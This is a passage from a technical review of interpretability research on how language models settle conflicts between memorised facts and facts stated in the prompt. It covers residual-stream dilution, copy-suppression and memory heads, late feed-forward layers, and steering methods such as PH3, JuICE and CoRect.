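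For the random pairs, the probe could always identify the right position almost perfectly from at least one layer, even on prompts the model answered incorrectly. For the documents, the best probe was also consistently more accurate than the model. Information about items in the middle of the prompt took more layers to appear. When the prompt contained more documents, the model answered correctly less often for positions where the probe's accuracy peaked in later layers. Late arrival may cause errors by leaving the model fewer layers to use the information, but some positions could also be harder both to locate and to read.

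Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode a passage's location without being able to quote it. Encoding that the answer is in item 57 doesn't supply the answer itself, so a reader head still has to copy it. The identifiers were random, so the model had no memorised pairings that could have overridden the context. When a model has the right document and gives a wrong answer, it may have failed to use the context even though no memorised fact competed with it.

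### Three ways to lose the context's answer

"Rome" can lose strength in three ways, and each calls for a different test:

- **Dilution.** The size of the whole vector grows, but the part that favours "Rome" stays the same.
- **Suppression.** A component writes against "Rome", which direct logit attribution can detect. Some attention heads do this to tokens that other heads have copied.
- **Failure to read.** Later layers don't use the information. It may stay at the token "Rome" because heads attend to the sink, or it may reach the answer position in a form that doesn't affect the output.

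*ReDeEP*'s claim that models fail to use or retain what their copying heads supplied could refer to any of these.

### What dilution can and can't do

Let $d = w_{\text{Rome}} - w_{\text{Paris}}$ be the difference between the two cities' rows in the unembedding, $h$ the residual stream before some late layers, and $s$ the size by which the final normalisation would divide it. The margin at that point is $m = d \cdot h / s$. Suppose the late layers add a vector $v$ that is unrelated to the choice between the cities, so that $d \cdot v = 0$, and the size becomes $s'$. Then

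$$m' = \frac{d \cdot (h + v)}{s'} = \frac{d \cdot h}{s'} = \frac{s}{s'}\, m$$

Both sizes are positive, so $m'$ has the same sign as $m$. To put "Paris" ahead, the late layers must write along $d$, with $d \cdot v < -\,d \cdot h$.

A vector with two numbers shows the difference. The first number favours "Rome" when positive and "Paris" when negative, and the second is unrelated to either. The margin is five times the first number divided by the vector's length.

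| Late layers add | Final vector | Length | Margin | Rome : Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 4) | 5.0 | +3.0 | 95 : 5 |
| 8 units of unrelated material | (3, 12) | 12.4 | +1.2 | 77 : 23 |
| 36 units of unrelated material | (3, 40) | 40.1 | +0.4 | 59 : 41 |
| 4 units towards "Paris" | (−1, 4) | 4.1 | −1.2 | 23 : 77 |

However much unrelated material the layers add, "Rome" stays ahead, but four units in the right direction reverse the answer.

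A small exception is that some models, including GPT-2, add a fixed learned vector after the division, and dilution doesn't shrink it. If that vector favoured "Paris" by 0.2, shrinking another answer's lead of 3.0 by more than a factor of 15 would put "Paris" ahead. Llama models don't add this vector.

The same argument applies to every pair of tokens. Apart from this exception, then, dilution alone can't explain the cases where Ma and colleagues saw the document's answer fall in rank. If the logit lens was accurate in those cases, some component must have written against that answer or in favour of another token.

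Dilution can still cause a reversal indirectly, because each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream. Suppose a late neuron adds 4 units towards "Rome" whenever the first number, divided by the vector's length, is above 0.5, and another component always adds 4 units towards "Paris". Starting from (3, 4), the ratio is 0.6, so the neuron fires, the two additions cancel, and "Rome" wins with a margin of +3.0. If an earlier layer first adds 8 units of material that favours neither city, the ratio falls to 0.24 and the neuron doesn't fire. The vector then ends at (−1, 12), and "Paris" wins with a margin of −0.4.

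### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Some neurons produce almost pure dilution. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward layer, which write strongly in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. This writing makes the residual vector larger, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less confident. To check this, they ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its original value. For randomly chosen neurons, the two ablations had about the same effect. For entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

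Copying can activate entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token sequences that each appeared twice in a row. During the second copy, they held one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first copy, and the entropy of the model's predictions (how widely it spreads its probability) fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been making the model much less certain about the copied tokens. Disabling the strongest induction head sharply reduced the neuron's activity, so the induction heads were helping to activate it.

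Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons help memorised answers override the context. In five models, they ablated these neurons by replacing their activity with its average, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". This changed memorised answers to context answers in 0.0% to 2.2% of cases. Ablating random neurons did so in 0.2% to 1.2% of cases, and had the larger effect in three of the five models. Ablating entropy neurons had a clearer effect on answers that came from neither memory nor the context, changing up to 6.2% of them to the context answer.

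Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress context copying, but these numbers give little reason to think that the neurons explain memorised answers. The derivation predicts a weak effect for neurons that mainly dilute. However, the result depends on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, setting the neurons to average values changed the source of the answer on 0.5% of prompts, while setting them near the top of their range changed it on 99.5%. Such extreme values may simply disrupt the output.

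### How quickly the stream grows

Ordinary layers also cause dilution, because each one adds to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate of the stream's length. If $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared length of the total is $L$ and the stream's length is about $\sqrt{L}$. After 36 layers, a layer would need an output about six times as long as a typical earlier layer's to overwrite the whole stream.

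In real models, the residual stream's length often grows faster than this. In GPT-2 XL, it increases by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, so it is 2.4 times as long after 20 layers. A contribution to "Rome" that no later layer reinforces would fall to about 41% of its original share. *SiameseNorm* (2026) also reports near-exponential growth in models that normalise each layer's input, as most current models do.

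But the stream's growth also makes it harder for late layers to override the context. *SiameseNorm* calls the weak influence of late layers on an already large stream "signal dilution". *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that later layers need ever larger outputs to change the stream's direction, while weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages such outputs. So an early lead for "Rome" becomes a smaller share of the stream, but a late layer also has to write more strongly to reverse it.

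Models may adapt to this growth during training. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), standard models learn to encode depth implicitly in their per-layer gains, the learned multipliers that rescale each layer's input. We therefore can't determine how much influence a layer has from the length of the stream alone.

### What each half of the network contributes

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this influence more directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. They divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the residual stream it was added to. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

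They also compared the direction of each output with that of the stream. In much of the first half, the outputs tended to point against the stream, which the researchers interpret as erasing information. After the midpoint, the outputs tended to point along it, strengthening what was already there. This doesn't fit well with the idea that late layers generally erase what came before. But the measure covers the whole vector, and a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" could be a tiny part of it, so a layer could strengthen most of the stream and still reverse the answer.

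Csordás and colleagues skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. When they skipped second-half layers only at earlier tokens, the predictions at later tokens barely changed. For the France prompt, this would mean that the upper layers matter at the answer position but contribute little at "France" or "Rome".

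Copying may happen at different layers in different tasks. When Csordás and colleagues erased an input token's vector partway through the network in arithmetic problems, the erasure had an effect until about the middle layers and very little after that. Gao and Gao's readers, by contrast, were still collecting labels in layers 21–29 of 36. If facts stated in the prompt behave like those labels, "Rome" may reach the answer position only shortly before the last layers, where each layer's contribution grows again.

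## What do attention heads contribute to each side?

Attention heads can bring both answers to the answer position, copying "Rome" from the false sentence and extracting "Paris" from the enriched vector at "France". Early experiments suggested that separate heads do these two jobs, so a researcher could choose the model's answer by strengthening some heads and weakening others. But later experiments found that some heads that favour the memorised answer suppress whatever the context states, true or false, and that others switched which answer they favoured when researchers expanded the false sentence into a paragraph.

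### Scaling a single head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, searched the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B for heads that promote either the context answer or the memorised one. They used direct logit attribution to measure each head's contribution to the preference margin on 100 capital-city prompts where the model gave the context answer and 100 where it gave the memorised one. They then multiplied the outputs of the most promising heads by different factors and chose the head that was best at changing answers in each direction as their "memory head" and "in-context head".

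The memory head had the larger effect. Across all 62,992 prompts, the model originally gave the context answer 26% of the time and the memorised answer 43% of the time. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 changed these rates to 86% and 4%, respectively.

Because the factor is negative, this intervention changes the margin more than an ablation would. If the head normally contributes −2.0 to the margin, removing it raises the margin by 2.0. Multiplying its contribution by −0.7 turns it into +1.4, so the margin rises by 3.4 and the head now pushes towards the context answer. The result shows that changing this head can control the answer, but not that the head normally decides it.

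Getting the model to answer from memory was much harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%, and reversing the in-context head raised it by about 6 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough here, because the feed-forward layers also store facts.

The intervention's large effect may come partly from making the model repeat the false sentence in the context. Before the intervention, 31% of outputs contained neither city, and most of these just repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Only 13% of outputs began with "The capital of [country] is". After the intervention, 91% did, and 92% of those continued with the context answer. Once the model has written this opening, an induction head can copy the city that followed it in the false sentence.

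Yu and colleagues also looked at what the memory head's weights can write into the residual stream. Many of the main directions corresponded to places, such as Italy, Greece and Brazil, so the head seems to deal with geography rather than truth in general. This fits the results on CounterFact, a dataset that also covers companies, people and other subjects, where the same intervention reduced both memorised and context answers and produced more invalid ones. Another head in the same model had a similar effect on capitals, but its directions had no recognisable theme.

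### Late heads that retrieve each answer

Jin and colleagues tested whole layers before individual heads. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, they disabled the attention or feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, separately for each part of the prompt. Disabling early feed-forward layers greatly changed the probability of the model's original answer, but disabling late ones had little effect. At the answer position, attention in the middle and late layers mattered most. The output of a single attention layer also matched the model's final answer far more often than the output of a feed-forward layer did, mainly from layer 24 onwards, whether that answer came from memory or from the context.

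Next, they blocked the answer position's attention to different parts of the prompt. Information about the relation ("capital") arrived first, followed by the country in the question. In the middle and late layers, the answer position then drew on the false sentence. On prompts where the model gave the memorised answer, blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, as expected, but blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence made "Paris" less likely. The false sentence also helps the model recall the right capital, because it mentions the country.

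GPT-2 XL produced its answer differently when the prompt contained a true sentence as well as a false one. It gave the answer that agreed with its memory 97.6% of the time, but mostly by copying "Paris" from the true sentence instead of extracting it from "France". An answer that matches the model's memory can therefore come entirely from copying the prompt.

Jin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the memorised answer and the context's answer were to each head, and labelled the top 5% for each as memory heads and context heads respectively. Memory heads extracted the memorised answer, context heads extracted the context's answer, and both groups were mostly in the middle and late layers. They conclude that the conflict arises when the outputs of these heads meet at the answer position, and suggest that the two kinds of head may be mutually exclusive.

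### Choosing heads to prune

Jin and colleagues then developed an intervention called PH3, which uses path patching to decide which heads to remove. To score a head's effect on the context answer, they do the following:

1. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the prompt again with a placeholder for an unknown word in place of "Rome", and save the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt a third time, holding every head at its original output except the one they are testing, which gets its output from the placeholder run.

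The head's score is the average drop in the preference margin:

$$S_c = \mathbb{E}\,[\,m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patched}}\,]$$

The score is positive when the head's response to "Rome" favours the context answer and negative when it favours the memorised one. To make the model follow the context, Jin and colleagues set the heads with the most negative scores to zero. To make it follow memory, they use a similar score, $S_m$, with the placeholder replacing "France" throughout and the sign of the margin reversed.

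The choice of placeholder affects which heads the method finds. A head that only reads "France" and writes "Paris" should have an $S_c$ near zero, because replacing "Rome" barely changes its input. Heads with a strongly negative $S_c$ respond to "Rome" by moving the margin away from it. So PH3 may strengthen the context answer mostly by removing heads that suppress "Rome" rather than heads that recall "Paris".

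Jin and colleagues chose the share of heads to prune by testing on 200 examples, and 5% usually worked well (60 heads in GPT-2 XL). They report these averages over eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on questions about capitals that the models could answer without the false sentence:

| Aim | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Give the memorised answer | 49.7% | 93.7% |
| Give the context answer | 50.3% | 88.8% |

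Pruning the heads identified using capitals also worked for other relations, but less evenly. On questions about which country a city is in, pruning raised the average rate of context answers from 62% to 88%, but the rate of memorised answers only from 37% to 55%. All the transfer tests with false sentences involved geography, so they can't show that the heads handle memory in general.

PH3 had a smaller effect on ordinary questions with retrieved passages. In the three models tested, pruning alone raised the share of correct answers found by 4.8 percentage points on average, and adding an instruction to use the passages increased the gain to 6.2 points. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the pruned heads may have other functions and that they did not measure the damage to those functions.

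The results for memorised answers are open to the objection Jiao and colleagues raise against patching from conflict-free prompts. Pruning the heads that copy "Rome" may remove the conflict rather than change how the model resolves it, so the choice between the two answers could still depend on something else.

### Winning by lowering the rival

A head can shift the preference margin towards memory by raising "Paris" or by lowering "Rome". Ortu and colleagues separated these two effects in GPT-2 small. They used 10,000 of their "Redefine" prompts, such as the one stating that Google developed the iPhone, and kept only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false sentence.

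GPT-2 favoured the context answer on 96% of the prompts. On average, the context answer pulled ahead after the fifth layer and its lead generally grew from there. Attention contributed more to this lead than the feed-forward layers did at almost every depth. This is probably less true of larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, the feed-forward layers contributed more to the memorised answer near the end of the network.

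Two heads in GPT-2's last two layers supplied about 70% of all the contributions against the context answer (33% and 37%). Both attended mainly to "Google", the false answer in the context, instead of "iPhone". The memorised answer, "Apple", gained relative to "Google" because each head lowered the score of "Google" by about 1.1, while neither gave "Apple" an unusual boost.

When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of memorised answers fell from 4.1% to 0.7%. When they instead multiplied each head's attention from the answer position to the false answer by five, the share rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, a similar change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

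More attention to the false answer makes the model less likely to give it. Attention only sets how strongly a head acts on a token, so if the head writes against the token it reads, more attention means more suppression. A reader looking only at a plot of attention weights would wrongly conclude that these heads support the context answer.

### Copy suppression

One of the two heads, the seventh in layer 10, had already been the subject of a detailed analysis. *Copy Suppression* describes what it does on ordinary text in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and":

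1. Earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will come next, because it appeared before.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to "love" in the text.
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

This is useful because language models tend to copy too readily. In another example, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", and the head lowers the score of "Adobe", which helps the model predict "passwords".

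The head's weights support this description. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 96% of tokens, when the researchers fed the head a pure prediction of the token, it attended most strongly to that token.

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' scores. To see how much of the head's effect remained, they compared the model's predictions with those from removing the head's direct effect entirely:

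$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Each $D$ measures how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. The result was 76.9%, averaged over a large sample of web text. This is unusually strong evidence about a single head because it covers ordinary text rather than one narrow task.

Nothing in these steps requires the model to know any facts. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports a similar pair of heads in models that learned only to sort lists. One head copies tokens and the other partly suppresses them. The suppressing head in GPT-2 reacts to the copying head's output, but the one in these models can't, because the two heads work in parallel.

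On the France prompt, a head like this would act only after other heads had made "Rome" a likely answer. It would then push the margin towards "Paris" near the end of the network, which would look very much like late override. But the early lead of "Rome" would cause this shift, and the head would contain no information about France.

### Does it matter whether the statement is true?

Ortu and colleagues describe the two heads as part of factual recall. Strengthening these heads should make the model worse at repeating a true statement if they suppress copying in general, but not if they suppress only falsehoods.

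Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, tested this by replacing each false answer in the prompts with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". The models gave the true answer less often as the heads were strengthened. In GPT-2, the share of correct answers fell below 90% when the heads' attention was multiplied by five and below 70% when it was multiplied by ten. In Pythia-6.9B, it also fell below 70% at a factor of ten, and most of the wrong answers were "the" or "also". This is good evidence for general copy suppression, at least in these two models.

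They also found a problem with the rise to 50% memorised answers. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the correct answer, as in "Apple A5 is created by". The model could give the "memorised" answer by copying it from the name. Campregher and colleagues therefore split the prompts, with the attention in the two heads multiplied by ten:

| GPT-2 prompts | Number | Memorised answer |
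|---|---|---|
| Subject's name contains the answer | 6,229 | 71% |
| Subject's name doesn't contain the answer | 3,771 | 23% |

When the name didn't contain the answer, the model gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. We would expect this from suppression without recall. Lowering the score for "Google" lets another word rank first, but that word is "Apple" only if something else has already given "Apple" a high score.

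Pythia-6.9B showed a much smaller difference between the two kinds of prompt. Where the name didn't contain the answer, strengthening the heads raised the share of memorised answers from about 30% to about 40%. The larger model could probably recall more of these facts, so it more often gave the true answer when the false one was suppressed. The gain was still only half of what Ortu and colleagues report for the full set of prompts.

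The wording of the prompt also mattered, as copying would predict. GPT-2 gave the memorised answer on 4% of prompts when both sentences had the usual form. When only the first sentence was changed, to "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google", the rate rose to 22% without any intervention, and multiplying the attention by five then raised it to 77%. When both sentences used the "Consider" form, the rate was below 1%. The model copies most reliably when the second sentence repeats the structure of the first, and suppression has more effect when copying is weaker.

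Two control experiments support the basic finding. Strengthening randomly chosen heads from the same layers rarely changed the answer unless the factor was above ten. Replacing "Redefine" with phrases such as "This is true" changed how strongly the heads acted, but not which answer they favoured.

These results also make the memory head that Yu and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4B harder to interpret. They identified it from the margin, which can't distinguish a head that raises "Paris" from one that lowers "Rome". Its geographical directions don't show which it does, since a head could use them to raise or lower the names of places. If it is a copy-suppression head, multiplying its output by −0.7 would turn it into a copying head, which would explain why the model followed the context so often. Copy suppression would also explain why strengthening the head added so few memorised answers.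 But this explanation is a guess, because a head that recalls capitals could produce some of the same results.

### Heads that change sides

A head's effect on the margin may differ from one set of prompts to another. Campregher and colleagues found that the type of answer strongly affected how much each head contributed. In GPT-2, the main heads varied in strength but kept favouring the same side, while some heads in Pythia-6.9B favoured different sides for different answer types. One Pythia head in layer 24 favoured the context answer when the answer was a place and the memorised answer when it was a language. Its average contribution over the whole dataset was only 0.03, so an experimenter who looked only at averages would have ignored it.

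The length of the conflicting text can also reverse a head's effect. Li and colleagues compared one-line false sentences with short, fluent paragraphs that repeated the same false claim, in a benchmark that later papers call ParaConflict. They ablated each head in Gemma-2B and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the context answer after a one-line sentence. After a paragraph, ablating two of the top four heads lowered that probability instead.

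| Head (layer, number) | Change in context answer's probability, one sentence | Change, paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Li and colleagues call these four "context heads" because removing them helps the context answer. In Jin and colleagues' terminology they would be memory heads, because when intact they work against the context answer. Under either label, heads 9,3 and 13,5 support one answer after a single sentence and the other after a paragraph.

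Fouilhé and colleagues describe this as a slight change in the degree of conflict and conclude that steering a single head may be unreliable. The change is larger than that, because the paragraph repeats the false answer several times and adds an explicit question. This creates more places to copy from and a different route to the answer. The comparison doesn't separate these differences, so it can't show which one reverses the heads.

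### One head with two jobs

Li and colleagues argue that influential heads "simultaneously contribute to both memory and context". To show how this could happen, they constructed a two-layer model with one head per layer. The model has to recall stored facts and continue repeated patterns by copying.

The first head marks each token with the one before it. The second head uses these marks to find the token to copy, but it can also attend to the subject of a fact, in which case it writes the stored answer instead of copying the subject. On a version of the France prompt, it would attend to both "Rome" and "France" and add the two results.

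Let $C_1$ be the head's attention score for "Rome" and $C_2$ its score for "France". Let $C_3$ be how strongly it copies what it reads and $C_4$ how strongly it writes the stored capital. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the context answer wins when

$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the memorised answer wins when the inequality goes the other way. With invented values of $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 2$, the two sides are 7.4 and 5.4, and the model answers "Rome". If training had stored the fact more strongly, with $C_4 = 3$, the right side would be 8.2 and the model would answer "Paris". The same head produces both answers, so calling it a memory head or a context head would describe only which side happened to be larger.

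Li and colleagues also prove, under further simplifications, that ordinary training can produce a head of this kind. The proof gives a reason to expect such heads, but a real model has hundreds of heads and could divide the work differently. Evidence that real heads change sides therefore has to come from experiments like the one on Gemma.

### Running the model twice

The two-layer model also shows why removing several heads at once can fail. Suppose an experimenter wants the memorised answer, "Paris", and finds that removing either head alone helps. With the first head gone, the second can no longer find "Rome", so it attends to "France" and writes "Paris". Removing the second head as well leaves nothing to write "Paris", so its removal helps only while the first head is working. This may be why intervening on ten helpful components in Gemma gave a worse result than intervening on three.

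In their solution, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), Li and colleagues first choose heads that behave consistently. They scale each head up and down on four examples, testing each example with no conflict, a one-line conflict and a paragraph-long conflict. They discard any head that makes the desired answer less likely in any of these conditions, then keep the best five or ten of the rest.

They then run the model on the prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads. During another run on the same prompt, they add a multiple of each saved output to the head's new output:

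$$o_h \leftarrow o_h + \beta\, o_h^{\text{saved}}$$

The factor $\beta$ is positive for heads that help the desired answer and negative for heads that hurt it. In the two-layer model, the second head's saved output mostly favours "Rome". During the repeat run, subtracting the first head's saved output removes that head's effect, so the second head writes "Paris" instead. Subtracting the second head's saved output then lowers "Rome" and leaves "Paris" in place.

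The clearest results came from tests with false paragraphs, in which Li and colleagues measured how often each model still gave the true answer, averaged over six relations. The one-run version uses the same selected heads but scales their current outputs instead of the saved ones.

| Model | No intervention | PH3 | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
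| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.8% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Phi-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.0% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 63.5% |

The last two columns use the same heads, so comparing them is the fairest test of running the model twice. The gain ranges from 3 percentage points in OLMo to 21 in Gemma. The choice of method mattered less for one-line conflicts. In Llama 2, PH3 reached 82.0% and JuICE 82.5%, and in OLMo PH3 did slightly better. JuICE caused little or no loss of accuracy on prompts without a conflict. Its heads were all chosen using examples about capitals, although the tests also covered athletes, authors and companies.

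After a false paragraph, the model almost never gave the true answer it had memorised, but a small intervention could often recover it. Li and colleagues chose the heads for their response to scaling and tuned the scaling factors to produce the desired answer, so the result doesn't show that these heads normally settle the conflict.

JuICE was less successful at making models follow the context. On five datasets, the average share of context answers rose from 43% to 67% in Llama 3 and from 48% to 52% in Phi-2. Much of the gain in Llama 3 came from a task that involves ending proverbs in an unfamiliar way, which Li and colleagues had also used to choose the heads. The rate on that task rose from 25% to 75%. It rose only from 19% to 35% on NQ-Swap, which is closer to answering from a document: the prompt contains a passage in which the answer has been replaced with another name.

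### What "memory head" can still mean

A head can count as a memory head in these experiments for at least three different reasons:

| What the head does on the France prompt | Does it need to store or retrieve the fact? |
|---|---|
| Attends to "France" and raises "Paris" | Yes |
| Attends to "Rome" and lowers it | No |
| Changes what later components read, which then favour "Paris" | Not necessarily |

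All three can lower the preference margin, and removing any of them can make the model answer "Rome". It is therefore safest to use the term for a head's net effect on a particular kind of prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* similarly distinguishes memory heads from context heads by their dominant function. Even that may be too strong for heads whose effect reverses when the answer type or context length changes.

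Before claiming that a head recalls the fact, an experimenter should check what it attends to and measure its effects on "Paris" and "Rome" separately. Another useful test is to strengthen the head when the prompt correctly says that the capital of France is Paris. A head that recalls the capital should make "Paris" more likely, whereas a copy-suppression head should make it less likely.

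## Do late feed-forward layers overwrite the context's answer?

The case that late feed-forward layers overwrite the context rests mainly on three papers, which mostly use documents that are correct on points the model gets wrong. In *ReDeEP*, Sun and colleagues found that these layers change a model's predictions more when the model strays from its document. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched off some of the layers, and the model gave fewer memorised answers. In *CoRect*, Ma and colleagues found that the document's answer is often the leading candidate partway through the network but not at the end.

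### Scoring context and memory separately

Sun and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a dataset of questions, news summaries and descriptions of data. Human annotators had marked where each response contradicted its source text or added something unsupported, both of which the paper calls hallucinations.

The external context score (ECS) measures how closely the output resembles the material an attention head read. For each head, the researchers took the 10% of context tokens it attended to most and averaged their final-layer vectors to get $e$. If $x$ is the final-layer vector of the current token, the score is the cosine similarity between the two:

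$$\text{ECS} = \frac{e \cdot x}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert}$$

The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. The logit lens gives one probability distribution just before the layer, $q$, and another just after it, $q'$. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

$$\text{PKS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \bar q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q' \,\|\, \bar q), \qquad \bar q = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + q')$$

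KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is zero if the layer leaves the prediction unchanged.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. The heads with the strongest link to hallucination also tended to be copying heads (correlations of 0.41 and 0.46). The late feed-forward layers had higher parametric scores on hallucinated responses than on truthful ones. Sun and colleagues call the late layers most strongly correlated with hallucination "Knowledge FFNs", and conclude that these layers add too much memorised knowledge to the residual stream.

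They tested this with two interventions on truthful responses. One replaced the attention pattern of 32 copying heads with random noise, and the other multiplied the output of five Knowledge FFNs by ten. Each intervention reduced the probability of the truthful response much more than the same change to nearby heads or layers did.

### Switching layers off

Huang and colleagues looked at how many neurons in each feed-forward layer were active. In the key-value formula, each memory $i$ has a match $m_i$ with the layer's input. Their activation ratio is the share of memories with a positive match:

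$$R_l = \frac{\text{number of memories in layer } l \text{ with } m_i > 0}{\text{number of memories in layer } l}$$

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this ratio was higher for responses labelled unfaithful than for faithful ones, but only in a narrow range of middle-to-deep layers. Larger Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern, typically between 60% and 85% of the way through the network.

They then zeroed the output of the eight layers with the largest gap and fine-tuned the model to use its documents. One part of the training rewarded the correct answer given the question and document. The other penalised the model unless the document made that answer much more likely than the question alone did.

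On CoFaithfulQA, a benchmark built for the study from six question-answering datasets, the share of outputs matching the document's answer rose from 63% to 70%, and the share matching the memorised answer fell from 11% to 6%. On ConFiQA, a benchmark with false documents, the average share matching the document's answer rose from 15% to 70%.

### Correct answers that lead and then lose

The most direct evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who counted 282 conflict cases in which the correct answer led in some layer and then lost, including 128 where it lost at the last step. They attribute these losses to feed-forward layers overwriting the evidence that attention has gathered.

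Their correction, CoRect, first chooses a token to protect. It runs the model once on the full prompt and once on the instructions alone, then looks for tokens that are more likely under the full prompt in the last few layers (ten for question answering). Among the best candidates, it favours tokens that appear in the context and receive a lot of attention in the final layer.

Next, it finds every feed-forward layer that lowers the chosen token's logit. If the layer's output is $u_l$ and the token's unembedding row is $w$, these are the layers with $u_l \cdot w < 0$. To each of them it adds

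$$\phi_l = -\alpha\, \frac{u_l \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the addition exactly cancels the layer's negative effect. This improved average accuracy across six datasets for all four models tested, without any training.

### What the parametric knowledge score measures

The parametric knowledge score measures any change a feed-forward layer makes to the prediction, whatever its direction or cause. This table shows the score for three hypothetical changes on the France prompt, assuming that "Rome" and "Paris" are the only two tokens.

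| Rome : Paris before the layer | After the layer | Change in preference margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 90 : 10 | +2.2 | 0.10 |
| 50 : 50 | 10 : 90 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| 99.9 : 0.1 | 99.1 : 0.9 | −2.2 | 0.002 |

A layer that strongly supports the context gets the same score as one that strongly supports memory. The score also depends on how certain the model already was. In the last row, the layer pushes towards "Paris" just as hard as in the second row, but its score is about fifty times lower.

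A hallucinating model might therefore score higher because it is less certain, even if its late layers have no more influence than usual. But Sun and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinations using perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own response a lower probability. In Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, this worked barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.51). So uncertainty at the output can't explain much of the difference, although uncertainty at the layers might.

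Another of their comparisons fits poorly with the idea that the score measures recall. The late layers scored higher on hallucinated responses than on truthful responses to questions the model could answer without the document. Sun and colleagues take this as support for their account, since a model that reads the document well needs its memory less. But they describe the hallucinated cases in a figure caption as ones where the model didn't know the answer. If so, the high scores came from cases where the model had no correct answer to recall, and possibly no stable memorised answer at all.

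Other papers interpret the same score differently. *LLM Microscope* (2025) predicts that a high score indicates a confident answer, and says that the score only "loosely" captures what the feed-forward weights contribute. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) still treats a high score as a sign of reliance on memorised information.

Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, objects that answers with the same meaning but different wording can get very different hallucination scores, sometimes more than 50% apart. Wang instead trains probes to estimate how uncertain the model is about the meaning of its answer, then measures how much that estimate changes across a feed-forward layer. This may handle differences in wording better, but it takes the absolute value of the change, so it also can't distinguish a push towards memory from one towards context.

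### Reusing the scores on another model's text

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, computed both scores in Qwen3-0.6b, a much smaller and newer model, on questions about company financial reports. The main pattern held. Every attention head had a higher context score on truthful responses, and every feed-forward layer except the last had a higher parametric score on hallucinated ones, especially late in the network. But they found no link between the context scores and copying heads, so that part of the original account may be specific to Llama.

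A classifier trained on Qwen's scores was then applied to answers written by GPT-4.1 mini. It detected 94% of the hallucinated responses, and 63% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. Its overall performance (an F1 of 75%) was about the same as on Qwen's own answers.

The detector is useful, but this result casts doubt on the claim that the parametric score shows memory overriding context. Qwen's weights did not produce GPT-4.1 mini's answers, so the scores must reflect something a different model can detect in the finished text, such as a poor match between the answer and the document. Tan and colleagues argue that a well-grounded answer should make any model rely more on the context. That may be true, but it concerns how a model processes an answer rather than how the answer was produced. The classifier also used both scores, so the context score may account for most of its performance.

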